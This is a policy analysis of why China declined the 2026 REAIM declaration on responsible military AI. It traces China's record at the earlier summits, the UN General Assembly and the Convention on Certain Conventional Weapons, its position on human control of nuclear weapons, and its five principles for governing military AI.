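# China's refusal to sign the REAIM 2026 declaration and its record on military AI governance

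## What the A Coruña declaration is and which states declined it

On 4 and 5 February 2026, delegations from 85 countries met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). By the end, 35 of them had endorsed the outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, which Spain's government also calls the A Coruña Declaration, but China and the United States had not. These totals come from *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report that the Pakistani newspaper Dawn carried the day after the summit.

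The A Coruña declaration, *Pathways to Action*, is not legally binding, so neither China nor the United States avoided an obligation by declining it. China's choice is still puzzling. It endorsed the first REAIM document, in The Hague in 2023, and declined the second, in Seoul in 2024, while its diplomats kept insisting that weapons must stay under human control. Chinese officials advocate making rules through the United Nations. A less charitable reading is that Beijing wants to avoid limits on its own forces. Fewer states endorsed the 2026 declaration than the roughly sixty that endorsed the 2024 document, so part of the explanation may have little to do with China. The United States had endorsed both earlier documents but declined this one amid strained relations with its European allies. *Pathways to Action* is the first REAIM document that neither country endorsed, according to *The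 Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary by two researchers at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore.

### What REAIM is

The Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM in 2023 as a series of summits on military AI. It covers weapons, intelligence, training, logistics and command, including software that advises commanders without firing anything. The series is not based on a treaty, and the host changes each time. Spain's foreign and defence ministries organised the 2026 summit, with the Netherlands and South Korea as co-hosts. South Korea had co-hosted the earlier Seoul summit with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Kenya will host the fourth summit in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027, as its Ministry of Defence announced in *Kenya to Host Global Military AI Summit in 2027* (2026).

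Those hosts are middle powers, states with some international influence but less than the United States or China. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, stress that such states have led the process from the start. China has neither hosted nor co-hosted a summit, and in A Coruña it was deciding whether to sign a declaration produced by a process that other governments run.

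According to the *FAQS* from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the hosts invited ministerial delegations from 160 countries and also expected companies, civil-society groups and think tanks. More than 1,500 people registered. *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026), an article in the Spanish defence ministry's magazine, Revista Española de Defensa, reports that over 1,000 took part. Some participants showed products in an exhibition area with live demonstrations, including Navantia, Spain's state-owned shipbuilder, which presented a digital system for naval vessels.

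Chinese participants outside the official delegation included Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who spoke on a panel about confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps, such as sharing policies or setting up crisis contacts, that lower the risk of one state misreading another. The centre's own account, CISS's *Xiao Qian Invited to Attend the Third REAIM Summit* (2026), lists a retired Indian major general and Lauren Kahn, co-author of the Council on Foreign Relations commentary, as fellow panellists. Xiao set out China's policy positions and described an unofficial dialogue on AI between Chinese and American experts. The list of endorsers, however, includes only states.

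### What the document contains

*Pathways to Action* has 28 numbered paragraphs. The endorsing states use the first six to describe the benefits and risks of military AI and what they see as REAIM's purpose. Paragraph 7 introduces the 21 recommendations in paragraphs 8 to 28. Five deal with law and general practice, nine with action inside each country, three with action between countries, and four with industry, universities and civil society.

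Reuters reported a commitment to "20 principles", but both the number and the word "principles" are slightly inaccurate. Reuters gave no breakdown. It may have reached 20 by leaving out paragraph 28, a request to future REAIM hosts, but that is a guess. The endorsing states say their principles are in the documents of 2023 and 2024. In the text that Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *REAIM Pathways to Action*, they present the new list as a move towards "operationalization", or putting those principles into practice.

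The first items on the list are compliance with international law, including international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), and the responsibility of people and states, rather than machines, for what AI systems do. Most of the rest are internal practices for armed forces: risk assessments, testing, training, legal reviews of new weapons, audit trails and clear chains of command. The endorsers also favour voluntary confidence-building measures between countries and help for states with less technical capacity.

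The declaration mentions autonomous weapons by name only in paragraph 3, where the endorsing states note that UN talks about them are under way. These weapons, once switched on, select and attack targets without further human action. The declaration doesn't ban any weapon or define autonomous weapons, so a government could endorse or object to it without contradicting its position on banning them.

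### What endorsement commits a state to

A state endorses a REAIM document by letting the host publish its name as a supporter. Parliaments do not ratify the text and courts cannot apply it as law, although newspapers usually write "sign", which suggests a treaty. The wording is also weak. In paragraph 7 the endorsing states "invite all stakeholders, as applicable", including themselves, to follow the recommendations. Several items are qualified further. For example, states are to share information on their policies and oversight arrangements "where consistent with national security", which lets each state judge what it can reveal. The document sets no deadline, does not require states to report progress and names no body to check whether they have followed the recommendations.

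A government that endorsed the declaration and then ignored it would violate no legal obligation. The main consequence would be that its critics could quote the declaration against it.

Analysts interpret the thin support for the declaration differently. RSIS's two researchers treat endorsement as an indicator of how far a state supports limits on military AI, and they find it worrying that so many attending states held back. Horowitz and Kahn give the content less weight, describing it as mostly common-sense commitments, and see the thin support as a symptom of wider geopolitical splintering. The fall from around sixty endorsements to 35 shows that something changed, but a single state's decision not to endorse does not by itself show which part of the text its government objected to, or whether it objected to the text at all.

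Later events support this for the United States and China, the two most prominent states that declined the declaration. In November 2026, nine months after they declined it, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By his account, the two leaders accepted a broad version of one of the declaration's themes, human judgement.

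### Who endorsed and who did not

The list of endorsers stayed open after the summit. It had 35 names on 5 February and 40 by 26 February, when RSIS published its commentary. By 6 July it had reached 45, according to *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* (Harjani, 2026). The Spanish foreign ministry's undated page, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), also lists 45. Neither China nor the United States is among them.

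The number of states that attended is less certain than the number that endorsed. Reuters and the Tsinghua centre both give 85 countries. *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026), the closing statement from the host, Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, refers to more than 80 delegations "from countries and international organisations", which would put the number of states somewhat lower. If 85 is right, the endorsers at the close made up 41 percent of those present, more than the "around a third" in the Reuters report. If the 45 states that have now endorsed the declaration all attended, about 40 of the governments present have still not done so.

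About two thirds of the states that endorsed the declaration are European. Four are African (Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal) and three are Latin American (Chile, Ecuador and Panama). The Asian states include Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the Philippines. Pakistan also endorsed it, despite being one of China's closest military partners. Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only France and the United Kingdom endorsed it.

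Russia, India and Israel are also missing from the list of endorsers, but the list does not show whether an absent state attended and refused or never attended. It is fair to say that China and the United States declined, because both sent delegations and then did not endorse the declaration. The same is true of some much smaller countries. During the summit, Spain's defence minister, Margarita Robles, met counterparts from Bolivia, Cape Verde, Kenya, North Macedonia and Mauritania, according to Revista Española de Defensa. Of these five countries, only Kenya is on the list. An ambition to lead the world in military AI is an unlikely reason for Mauritania's absence, and it need not be the reason for China's.

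Li Chijiang, deputy director-general of the arms control department in China's foreign ministry, led the Chinese delegation. In his speech to the summit he called for, among other things, weapon systems to always remain under human control. This account comes from an official Chinese summary, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated in *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The translated summary covers China's principles at some length, but it includes no reason for China's decision not to sign and no information on whether Li's team took part in negotiating the text. Geopolitechs also lists reasons for the decision, but they come from an analysis by Jin Liang, a reporter for the newspaper *Beijing Daily*, and not from a government statement.

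Horowitz and Kahn observed that the Chinese and American delegations were both substantially smaller than in Seoul, and took this as a sign of detachment. They may be right, but the hosts had asked for small delegations. The *Program (Tentative)* from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave the general format as "1 + 2", presumably a head of delegation and two companions. The rank of China's envoy is also weak evidence of detachment, since bad weather kept Spain's own foreign minister away and made its defence minister miss the opening. China sent an official responsible for the subject, and he spoke, which is hard to reconcile with a boycott.

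### The two UN settings

REAIM is one of several forums where governments discuss military AI. Much of China's record comes from two others, both at the United Nations, which differ in subject and in how they reach decisions.

One is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons likely to cause excessive suffering or to strike civilians and soldiers alike. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts has met under it in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems, the UN's term for the autonomous weapons described above. CCW members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text that all the others want. This rule appeals to militarily powerful states because nobody can outvote them, and it helps explain the slow pace. Horowitz and Kahn call the progress of such UN talks "glacial".

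The other setting is the General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote. Its disarmament committee, the First Committee, considers draft resolutions each autumn and can pass them by majority over any state's objections. The resolutions recommend action but are not legally binding. The Netherlands and South Korea, which founded REAIM, led resolutions on military AI there in 2024 and 2025. The first produced a report by the UN Secretary-General that gathered the views of states and other bodies, and the second led to three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Harjani notes that neither the report nor the exchanges have yet moved states towards agreement on specific points, and he sees a continuing use for REAIM on technical questions that do not suit the Assembly.

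China's absence from the A Coruña list is weaker evidence of what it wants than its votes in the UN General Assembly in New York or its written proposals at the CCW in Geneva. At the CCW, a state can prevent a decision by objecting. It cannot do this in the Assembly, but a recorded vote shows whether it voted for the resolution, voted against it or abstained. At a REAIM summit, the host publishes the document with the names of the states that agree, and a reluctant government can do nothing and leave no formal record of its position.

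## China at The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024

### China endorses the Call to Action

The first REAIM summit took place in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023 and drew about 1,700 participants from more than 80 countries. Tan Jian, China's ambassador to the Netherlands, led the Chinese delegation. In a speech on the second day, he said that China opposes seeking "absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI", according to *China attaches great importance to AI security governance*, a report on SHINE, the English-language site of the newspaper Shanghai Daily. He wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, and he opposed "man-made barriers" in science and technology. He was probably referring to the limits on exports of advanced chips to China that the United States had introduced four months earlier, although SHINE does not quote him naming any country.

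On the same day, his government endorsed the summit's outcome document, the Call to Action, which came from a process outside the United Nations. Three sources name China as an endorser, though their totals differ slightly. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) published a list of 57 endorsers. CGTN, China's international state broadcaster, counted China and the United States among more than 60 signatories in *China urges unity of all nations for 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023). Courthouse News Service, an American legal news agency that covered the conference, put the total at 60.

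In its February 2026 report on A Coruña, which the Indian news site ThePrint also carried, Reuters summarized both earlier summits by saying that around 60 nations, "excluding China but including the United States", had endorsed a "blueprint for action". This conflates two documents. China did not endorse the Blueprint for Action in Seoul, but it did endorse the Call to Action in The Hague. Reuters had reported this correctly in September 2024, when Lee, in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*, wrote that China was among the endorsers of 2023. A reader who relied on the 2026 sentence would miss China's change of course and conclude that it had never supported a REAIM document.

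China did not have to give up much to support the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023). In its 25 points, the endorsers mostly recognise risks, encourage research and invite states to write national strategies. They come closest to setting a limit in point 6, where they promise to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when armed forces use AI. In point 8 they acknowledge that a country which adopts AI too slowly may end up at a military disadvantage, then warn about the harm that hasty adoption can do. The text does not contain the words "nuclear" or "weapon". The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023) summarises the endorsers' agreement as being that responsible use of AI should be "higher on the political agenda".

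Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, complained at the time that states could still develop military AI "in any way they see fit" as long as they called it responsible. China's state broadcaster, CGTN, quoted her even though China had just endorsed the document. If she was right, we can infer almost nothing from the endorsement about which limits China would accept. But in February 2023 China endorsed a document written elsewhere even though Tan had stated its preference for the UN, so the choice of forum alone doesn't explain the later refusals.

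### China declines the Blueprint for Action

The second summit met in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024), from the think tank Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, reports that 96 countries attended and 61 endorsed the outcome document, the Blueprint for Action. It says 30 countries did not endorse it, and Reuters gave a similar figure, but the foundation's own totals leave 35. China was among these countries, while Russia was absent because the hosts had not invited it after its invasion of Ukraine, according to *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), from the French news agency AFP.

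Ma Shengkun, a deputy director-general in the arms control department of China's foreign ministry, led the delegation. China sent an official of the same rank from the same department, Li Chijiang, to A Coruña in 2026. Ma told the meeting that all countries, "especially the major powers", should be prudent in using military AI, respect each other's security concerns, avoid misperception and miscalculation, and prevent an arms race. He also encouraged governments to assess risks, train personnel and manage different AI systems according to their grade. This account comes from the state news agency Xinhua, as carried in *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) in Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party's People's Daily.

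Very little of what Ma said conflicts with REAIM's Blueprint for Action (2024), which he did not endorse. Its third paragraph lists an arms race, miscalculation and escalation among the dangers of military AI, and its tenth commits endorsers to discussing training programmes and rigorous testing. The published parts of his speech include no objection to any particular passage.

The foreign ministry said little more the next day. According to its transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), a reporter from Dragon TV, a Shanghai broadcaster, asked Mao for details of the summit without mentioning the Blueprint. Mao replied that China had sent a delegation "upon invitation" and had set out five principles of AI governance, which "were well recognized by other parties". She added that China would remain "open and constructive", but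 did not mention the Blueprint or that China had declined to endorse it. Reporters from Reuters, AFP and the Japanese broadcaster NHK asked about European investment, flooding in Vietnam, joint drills with Russia and American tariffs, and nobody asked why China had not signed.

Global Times mentioned the refusal only to complain that Reuters and other foreign media had "hyped" it. It did not deny the reports or give a reason for the refusal. AFP asked the Chinese embassy in Seoul for comment on the day of the decision and received no immediate answer.

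### The clause on nuclear weapons

Seventeen months later, in the week of the A Coruña summit, the American law and policy journal Just Security published *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The article attributes China's refusal in Seoul mainly to the Blueprint's language on nuclear weapons. In paragraph 5 of the Blueprint, the endorsers attach particular importance to keeping "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" a state's decisions about using nuclear weapons. They add that this does not prejudice the goal of a world without such weapons.

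Just Security gives no source for the explanation. It quotes no delegate, cites no Chinese document and does not say whether its authors heard the objection themselves. They had followed the process for some time and had written about the Seoul summit before it opened, so they may well have spoken to people in the negotiations, but readers cannot check this. Neither Ma's reported remarks nor Mao's briefing mentions nuclear weapons, and the press coverage from September 2024 contains no account by a delegate or a Chinese scholar that confirms or contradicts the explanation. AFP's headline, about China refusing to sign an agreement "to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons", suggests a motive that the article does not report.

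Some circumstantial evidence supports this. In the summer of 2024 Tarun Chhabra, a technology official on the US National Security Council, said that autonomous systems should not be "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon" and that every country should sign up to that position. The White House had disclosed that China would not, according to *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024), an item in GZERO Media's American newsletter on world politics. Experts had told GZERO that China favoured human control of powerful weapons in general but avoided direct statements about nuclear ones. Washington had therefore been asking Beijing for this commitment, without success, shortly before a version of it appeared in the Blueprint. An analysis published four months after the Seoul summit listed human control over nuclear weapons among three points in the Blueprint that could matter most for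 later rules (RSIS, 2025).

India and Israel also attended the Seoul summit and declined the Blueprint, as the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada notes, but this is weak evidence that nuclear powers outside the Western alliance shared an objection to paragraph 5. Neither country is on the Dutch list of endorsers from 2023, when the text did not address nuclear weapons. China had endorsed the 2023 text, so only its refusal in Seoul needs a new explanation.

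Chinese diplomats may also have disliked two passages other than paragraph 5. In paragraph 6, the endorsers want "robust control and security measures to prevent irresponsible actors from acquiring" harmful military AI. A government that had spent two years under American chip controls might read this as approval of them, even though the drafters added that such measures should not undermine fair access to civilian AI. In paragraph 19, the endorsers acknowledge a list of related initiatives, including the Political Declaration on military AI that the United States had launched at the Hague summit. These are guesses from the wording, and Just Security mentions neither passage. Writing shortly after the summit, the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada pointed to strategic reasons, namely competition with the United States, the effect of the chip controls, and a preference for UN-led frameworks,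 and did not cite the nuclear clause or any other part of the text. It attributed the suspicion about military competition only to "some observers".

The reported nuclear explanation is plausible and fits the timing. It is still the most specific one available, but nobody has confirmed it.

### What Xi and Biden agreed in Lima

On 16 November 2024, less than ten weeks after the Seoul summit ended, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima, Peru. China and the United States affirmed there that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The UN General Assembly later quoted those words in a resolution on the subject.

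China accepted this sentence in the Lima statement two months after refusing the Blueprint, so it probably did not refuse because it wanted to let machines decide on nuclear war. Just Security may still be right about the clause, since the Seoul wording covers more than the Lima wording.

The Seoul wording covers more of a nuclear decision than the Lima wording does. Suppose an AI system combines satellite and radar data and reports that missiles are approaching. Officers assess the report and prepare options, the country's leader chooses one, and communications systems carry the order to the crews who launch the weapons. The Lima wording applies to the leader's choice, while the Seoul wording also applies to the "critical" steps that inform that choice and those that carry it out. A state could therefore leave the warning entirely to software under the Lima wording, so long as a person made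 the final decision, but not under the Seoul wording, because a warning of nuclear attack is critical to that decision.

RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, by Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani, describes nuclear command, control and communications as connected systems for situational awareness, planning, decision-making, force management and executing commands. Read literally, the Lima statement covers only one of these five functions, and the other four carry much of the risk. The paper notes that there is little data to train a system for such rare and secret events, so it may perform well in simulations and then raise a false alarm in a real crisis. An operator under pressure may also trust its output too readily, since a computer's recommendation can look more objective than a colleague's. A leader can therefore be fully in control of the final decision and still base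 it on a mistake that no one has checked.

The gap is narrower if the texts are read generously in China's favour. The Blueprint does not define "critical" or "involvement", and a government could argue that an officer who glances at an automated warning is involved. It could also argue that nobody controls a decision if a machine has supplied all the facts, in which case the Lima promise would partly cover warning systems. China has not said which reading it accepts in any of the public statements quoted here.

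The source of the wording may also have mattered. The General Assembly attributes the phrase about "informing and executing sovereign decisions" to France and the United Kingdom, as an expression of their "long-standing policy". Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit. By endorsing the Blueprint, China would have adopted a formula that two Western nuclear powers use for their own arsenals, in a document from a summit it had no part in hosting. In Lima, by contrast, it agreed a shorter formula directly with the United States.

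Breadth, authorship or ordinary bargaining could each explain the different answers. The Americans had wanted a commitment for months, and Beijing may have preferred to save it for a meeting between the two presidents rather than give it to a deputy director-general in Seoul. The dates are consistent with this, but no participant has said so on the record. It is equally possible that China changed its mind.

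### China abstains on resolution 80/23

A year later the General Assembly took up the same subject, this time with a recorded vote. Mexico proposed a resolution on AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons. It passed the First Committee by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. RSIS lists China, India and Pakistan among the abstainers. The other six nuclear-armed states (France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) voted against it.

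In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they include AI. The demand therefore applies to the whole chain from warning to launch, without the Blueprint's restriction to critical actions. The Assembly also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies and doctrines confirming that such systems will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own. In Lima, China had accepted no comparable request to publish.

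The sponsors had tried to build on what China had already said. In the preamble, the Assembly takes note of the Lima affirmation and urges other states to make similar ones. China still abstained, and the United States, which had made the same commitment, voted no. France and the United Kingdom also voted no, although the preamble cites their formula too. A refusal to support 80/23 is therefore poor evidence that a government rejects human control over nuclear decisions. India's delegate, for example, told the committee that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons and then explained why India had abstained, according to the UN's automatic transcript of the session, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

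China's own explanation for its vote is harder to establish. In *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, lists China among the delegations that explained their votes on Mexico's draft, but it does not reproduce the explanation. RSIS describes China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states, also without quoting it.

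That description could cover several positions, because the other nuclear-armed states gave different reasons. Russia's delegate called the initiative premature because governments do not yet agree on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, and wanted the matter discussed mainly among nuclear-armed states, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text left out the benefits AI could bring to command systems. Pakistan thought it neglected both other nuclear uses of AI and the differences in what nuclear-armed states disclose. Some states without nuclear weapons had similar concerns, including Japan, which abstained because it wanted the text to balance risks and opportunities better, and Australia, which asked for the same change but voted in favour.

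On 30 October 2025, China's delegate explained why China would vote against a Japanese draft resolution on nuclear disarmament. The delegate objected in part that some countries were trying to turn transparency measures into uniform standards. Nuclear forces, policies and security conditions differ from state to state, the delegate said, so each country should take such measures voluntarily. The same objection applies to the request in 80/23 for published doctrines, even though the Assembly asks for information only "without prejudice to national security". If China explained its abstention on 80/23 in the same way, its difficulty was more with disclosure than with human control. This is an inference from a speech about a different text, though the same delegation gave it in the same week.

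The American delegation took a harsher view of Chinese reticence, telling the committee on 3 November that China was expanding its nuclear forces "rapidly and opaquely", in the largest build-up since the end of the Cold War. It did not claim that China was giving AI a role in launch decisions. A growing arsenal needs new warning and communications systems, and a government still designing them has a practical reason to avoid promising how they will work.

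There is little sign that China's position on nuclear command changed in 2026. The Assembly had put the subject on its agenda for that autumn, which gave China a chance to explain its abstention more fully or vote differently. The understanding between Trump and Xi that the US Treasury secretary described in November 2026 concerns human involvement in military decisions generally, so on warning systems and the transmission of orders it is no more precise than the Lima statement. China declined to sign the 2026 declaration in A Coruña even though it has no nuclear clause, so such a clause could not have been the obstacle there.

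## China's own case: human control, restraint by the strongest powers, and rules made at the UN

The Chinese government has not said publicly what, if anything, it disliked in the 2026 declaration. On 5 February, the second day of the summit, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian took questions on the expiry of New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, among other subjects. Nobody asked about REAIM and Lin did not raise it, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on February 5, 2026*. The summit did not come up at his *Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2026* either.

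The official summary of Li Chijiang's speech contains no reason for not signing either. As of July 2026, the newest position document on the arms control department's English list was *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, from September 2025, before the summit. Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, had an opportunity to explain on 23 February, when he addressed the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum where 65 states negotiate arms treaties. In his *Statement at the High-Level Segment of the Conference on Disarmament* (Shen, 2026), he called for an international framework on military AI but did not mention the summit, which had ended 18 days earlier. No official explanation has come to light since.

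Since 2021, Chinese officials have argued in similar terms that people must control weapons that use AI, that the strongest powers have a special duty of restraint, and that all states should write the rules for military AI together at the UN. A government with these views could reasonably decline to sign the declaration, but no official has given them as China's reason.

### The five principles

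Li presented five principles in A Coruña under the label "human-centered military artificial intelligence". Under the first, prudence and responsibility, he urged governments to "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage" and to protect the strategic balance, in Geopolitechs' translation of the official summary. In a more detailed submission to the UN in April 2025, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security*, the foreign ministry had asked all countries, "especially those major countries", not to undermine the legitimate security interests of others.

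Qi Haotian, a security scholar at Peking University, explains why a large lead in AI could be dangerous. His essay appears in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University's security centre. If AI helps a strong country find a weaker one's hidden nuclear missiles, the weaker country may fear losing them in a surprise attack and may feel pressure to fire first in a crisis. The strong country's advantage then makes both countries less safe. This is the best part of China's case because a reader can accept it without trusting Beijing.

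The principle also applies to China. In nuclear disarmament, Chinese officials say that the countries with the largest arsenals must cut first, and Lin repeated on 5 February that China would not join negotiations "for the time-being" because its forces are much smaller. The same excuse is harder to use for AI, since the official summary of Li's speech describes China as "a major artificial intelligence power". The word "absolute" also allows a government to pursue a substantial lead while denying that it wants an absolute one.

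The second principle, putting people first, requires states to follow international humanitarian law and keep "relevant weapon systems" under human control. The ministry's 2025 submission adds that a human must always bear final responsibility, so a commander could not blame the software for an unlawful strike. But it does not specify how much control is enough, such as whether a person must approve each attack or only be able to call one off.

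Under the third principle, "AI for good", states should use military AI in ways that help maintain peace and reduce collateral casualties. Li's example was China's use of AI in peacekeeping and humanitarian assistance. The principle is a weak restriction because nearly every government says its armed forces protect peace.

Agile governance, the fourth, means revising rules as the technology changes and matching them to the risk. A program that schedules truck repairs, for instance, would need less scrutiny than one that proposes targets. In its 2025 submission, the ministry suggested a system of testing and assessment based on risk levels. It left each country to write its own laws and ethical guidelines according to "national conditions" and proposed no outside inspection.

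The fifth principle is multilateralism. Li asked states to support the UN and build governance frameworks on broad consensus. But China does not reject every other forum. In the same submission, the ministry welcomed "inclusive platforms for discussion by all parties", which could include REAIM.

Very little of this was new. Mao Ning had listed the same five principles, in nearly the same order, after the Seoul summit. The clearest addition in the published accounts is Li's statement that China "will advance military intelligentization" (build AI into weapons, command and planning) while avoiding an arms race and keeping its policies transparent. Ma Shengkun may have said something similar in Seoul that the short press reports of his speech left out. Li's wording closely follows a government white paper published ten weeks earlier.

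### How the position developed after 2021

Li Song, then China's disarmament ambassador, presented the original version in Geneva on 13 December 2021, at a review conference of the CCW. Xinhua (2021) reported that he called it China's first proposal on regulating military AI and the first of its kind under that convention. "Countries, especially great powers, should exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems," he said, according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*.

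The paper he presented, the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), already contained all five of the later principles, though the ministry arranged them under eight headings. Some of China's requests in it were more concrete than anything Li Chijiang said in A Coruña. China asked states to keep weapon systems under human control and make efforts "to ensure human suspension at any time", so that a person could stop a system after it had started. It also asked them to restrain their own research and development, limit the military use of AI data and avoid using technologies prematurely where the consequences could be serious.

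The 2025 submission, the military AI section of the white paper and the summary of Li's speech all omit the earlier requests for a human ability to stop a weapon at any time, restraint in research and limits on military data. China has not withdrawn these requests. The foreign ministry cited the 2021 paper with approval in its 2025 submission, and a speech summary has little room for detail. But the versions that Chinese officials now repeat place fewer demands on weapons developers than the original did.

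The defence ministry uses the same language as the diplomats. In November 2023, between the Hague and Seoul summits, its spokesperson Wu Qian answered a question about reports that China and the United States might agree to limit the unsupervised military use of AI. He urged major powers to be prudent and said weapon systems should remain under human control forever, according to the ministry's statement *Jointly Regulating the Development of Military AI Applications* (2023).

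Two years later the government set out its policy on all kinds of weapons in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office. In the part on military AI, the government says that "human beings rather than weapons" should decide the outcome of a war. It also accuses "a certain country" of seeking absolute strategic superiority. Other details, such as the Golden Dome missile defence system, make it plain that this country is the United States. Sabine Mokry, in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (2025), interprets the white paper as a sign that the government wants to shape new security rules and is contesting American behaviour more forcefully.

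Five weeks after A Coruña, China's defence ministry applied the principles to a current dispute. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, an American AI company, for refusing to let its Claude model be used for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal warfare. On 11 March a journalist asked ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin about this pressure on American companies and the US use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang warned against "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" and said that the disaster in the film *The Terminator* could come true. The ministry published the exchange in Chinese and English as *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI*.

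The two versions differ on the most important point about human control. In the English text, which Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026) followed, Jiang says that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". The Chinese text has only the broader statement that people should lead in military uses of AI. A translator probably added the clause from the standard formula, since Wu had used the full phrase in Chinese in 2023, and it would be a mistake to read the difference as a change of policy.

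Some Chinese scholars criticised Washington in similar terms. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University argued that the Pentagon's demands could fuel an AI arms race, and that lethal autonomous weapons conflict with the legal duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep an accountable human in command. His legal objection would apply equally to Chinese autonomous weapons. The defence ministry's spokesperson was asked and spoke only about American forces, so he named no use of AI that China has ruled out for its own.

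### Why China wants the rules made at the UN

Chinese officials have not publicly named REAIM when making their argument about rule-making, but their documents and the work of Chinese scholars contain every part of that argument.

The case for making rules at the UN begins with who prepares the text. Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands worked with partners including France and Kenya in the run-up to the 2026 summit, according to *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. A small group like this can decide which risks a document covers and what counts as responsible conduct. Other governments can comment, but in the end they can only sign or decline to sign. If enough of them sign, the group can present its text as the international standard.

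Countries that already use military AI benefit most from this, because they have had time to write policies and testing procedures. They can offer their existing practice as the model and change nothing at home, while a country that started later has to adapt or look irresponsible. Zhu Rongsheng, an expert affiliated with Tsinghua's security centre, and Su Shi, then an undergraduate at Chang'an University, made this argument five weeks after the Hague summit in *Trends and New Developments in the Global Security Governance of AI* (Zhu and Su, 2023). In their view, Western countries use "soft rules", which have no legal force, to build their own advantage. They suggest that technologically strong states may prefer to regulate how armies behave rather than which weapons they own until their lead is secure.

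Zhu and Su take their example of how a club's text can spread from civilian AI. In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published a set of AI principles, which the G20, whose members include China and Russia, then adopted. Zhu and Su find that the final OECD text largely matched the tone of an American executive order on AI, and they quote a White House official who celebrated it as expressing the shared values of "like-minded" democracies. The example is less damaging than they suggest, because the G20 works by consensus and China could have refused. But it shows why a Chinese official might worry about a document with no legal force.

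The Chinese government argues in its 2025 white paper that rules "certain country blocs" write for themselves cannot replace norms that all states accept, and must not become an excuse for sanctions. Sanctions are a practical concern for China, which is under American chip controls. If a group of states defines responsible military AI, its members could later cite that definition when they refuse to sell technology to a country they consider irresponsible.

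At the UN, by contrast, a small or late-developing state can help change a draft as well as accept or reject it. China's preference for this route is older than military AI. China and Russia submitted a draft treaty on weapons in outer space to the Conference on Disarmament in 2008, and in 2011 they and other states sent a code of conduct on information security to the General Assembly. A few states wrote those texts too. The difference, on China's account, is that they went to bodies where the other members could negotiate over them.

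Western specialists accept part of this. Tobias Vestner and Simon Cleobury, writing in Just Security about the A Coruña summit, call the General Assembly process "more formal and inclusive (from a State perspective)". The bracketed qualification matters because REAIM also includes companies, universities and civil-society groups, and companies build much of the technology.

Critics of the UN usually object that it is slow. Shen answered this in February 2026 by blaming governments that put their own interests first and pursue confrontation between blocs, rather than the UN bodies. He may be right about the cause, but armed forces are adopting AI in the meantime. Horowitz and Kahn see REAIM as a way to connect UN diplomats, who focus on restrictions, with militaries that already use the systems. They warn that UN negotiations could lose touch with what those militaries are doing.

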